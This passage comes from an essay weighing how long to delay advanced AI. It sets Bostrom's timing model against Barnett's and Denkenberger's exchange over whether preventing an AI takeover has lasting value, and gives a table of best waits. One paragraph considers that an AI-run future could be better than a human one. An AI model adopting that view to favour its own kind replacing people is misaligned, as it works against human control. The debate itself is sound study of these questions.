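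Denkenberger, another reader, made essentially this argument. The two futures are very unlikely to be worth exactly the same, and a tiny difference is enough. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it, in which case the gain would be a somewhat longer period of human control over the Earth, which is very short by cosmic standards. Denkenberger answered that this objection requires a later takeover to be nearly certain. Even if one is 99% likely, preventing a takeover now still leaves a 1% chance of lasting human control. That cuts the 5.5 million years in the example above to 55,000, still far longer than any pause people are considering.

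AI might also fail to replace us. Toby Tremlett pointed out that people could use AI to make biological weapons before it could run power stations and maintain itself, in which case it would not outlast humanity for long. Dylan Richardson doubted that artificial minds would resemble ours closely enough to build a civilisation, and some people doubt that they could be conscious. Barnett sees no good reason to believe that only biological brains can have experiences that matter. If he is right, a future run by AI could be very good, and if it were better than ours, preventing replacement would be a loss. But neither possibility makes the long-run difference zero.

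### How much weight the future needs

A person can give future generations some weight without counting every possible life equally. We can extend Bostrom's timing model to cover such views by adding a value for humanity's survival beyond the launch. The natural unit for this value is the total extra life that a successful launch could give people now alive, about 11 trillion years.

In the next table, the risk again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The death rate is still Bostrom's 2.5%, and nothing else is assumed to threaten humanity during the wait.

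| Value of humanity's survival, as a multiple of the extra life for people now alive | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months |
| 1 | 7 years |
| 10 | 28 years |
| 100 | 56 years |
| 10^19, from Bostrom's count of biological people in the Virgo Supercluster | 176 years |

The person-affecting answer changes quickly if humanity's survival has any value of its own. Someone who values all of humanity's later history only as much as the extra life of the present generation should wait ten times as long as someone who gives that history no value.

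The two conclusions about delay can therefore follow from the same death rates, risk estimates and cosmology. They differ because only one assumes that a decision made now can do good, in expectation, by making it more likely that later lives exist and go well. Bostrom's 2026 model omits this assumption because it doesn't count those lives, and Barnett rejects it because he thinks we cannot predict our effect on them. Without it, close to 1% of the people who matter die in each year of waiting for life-saving technology, and only a large gain in safety can make up for that. Even then, the reason for haste is medical, so a civilisation that already had the medicine could delay launching its spacecraft.
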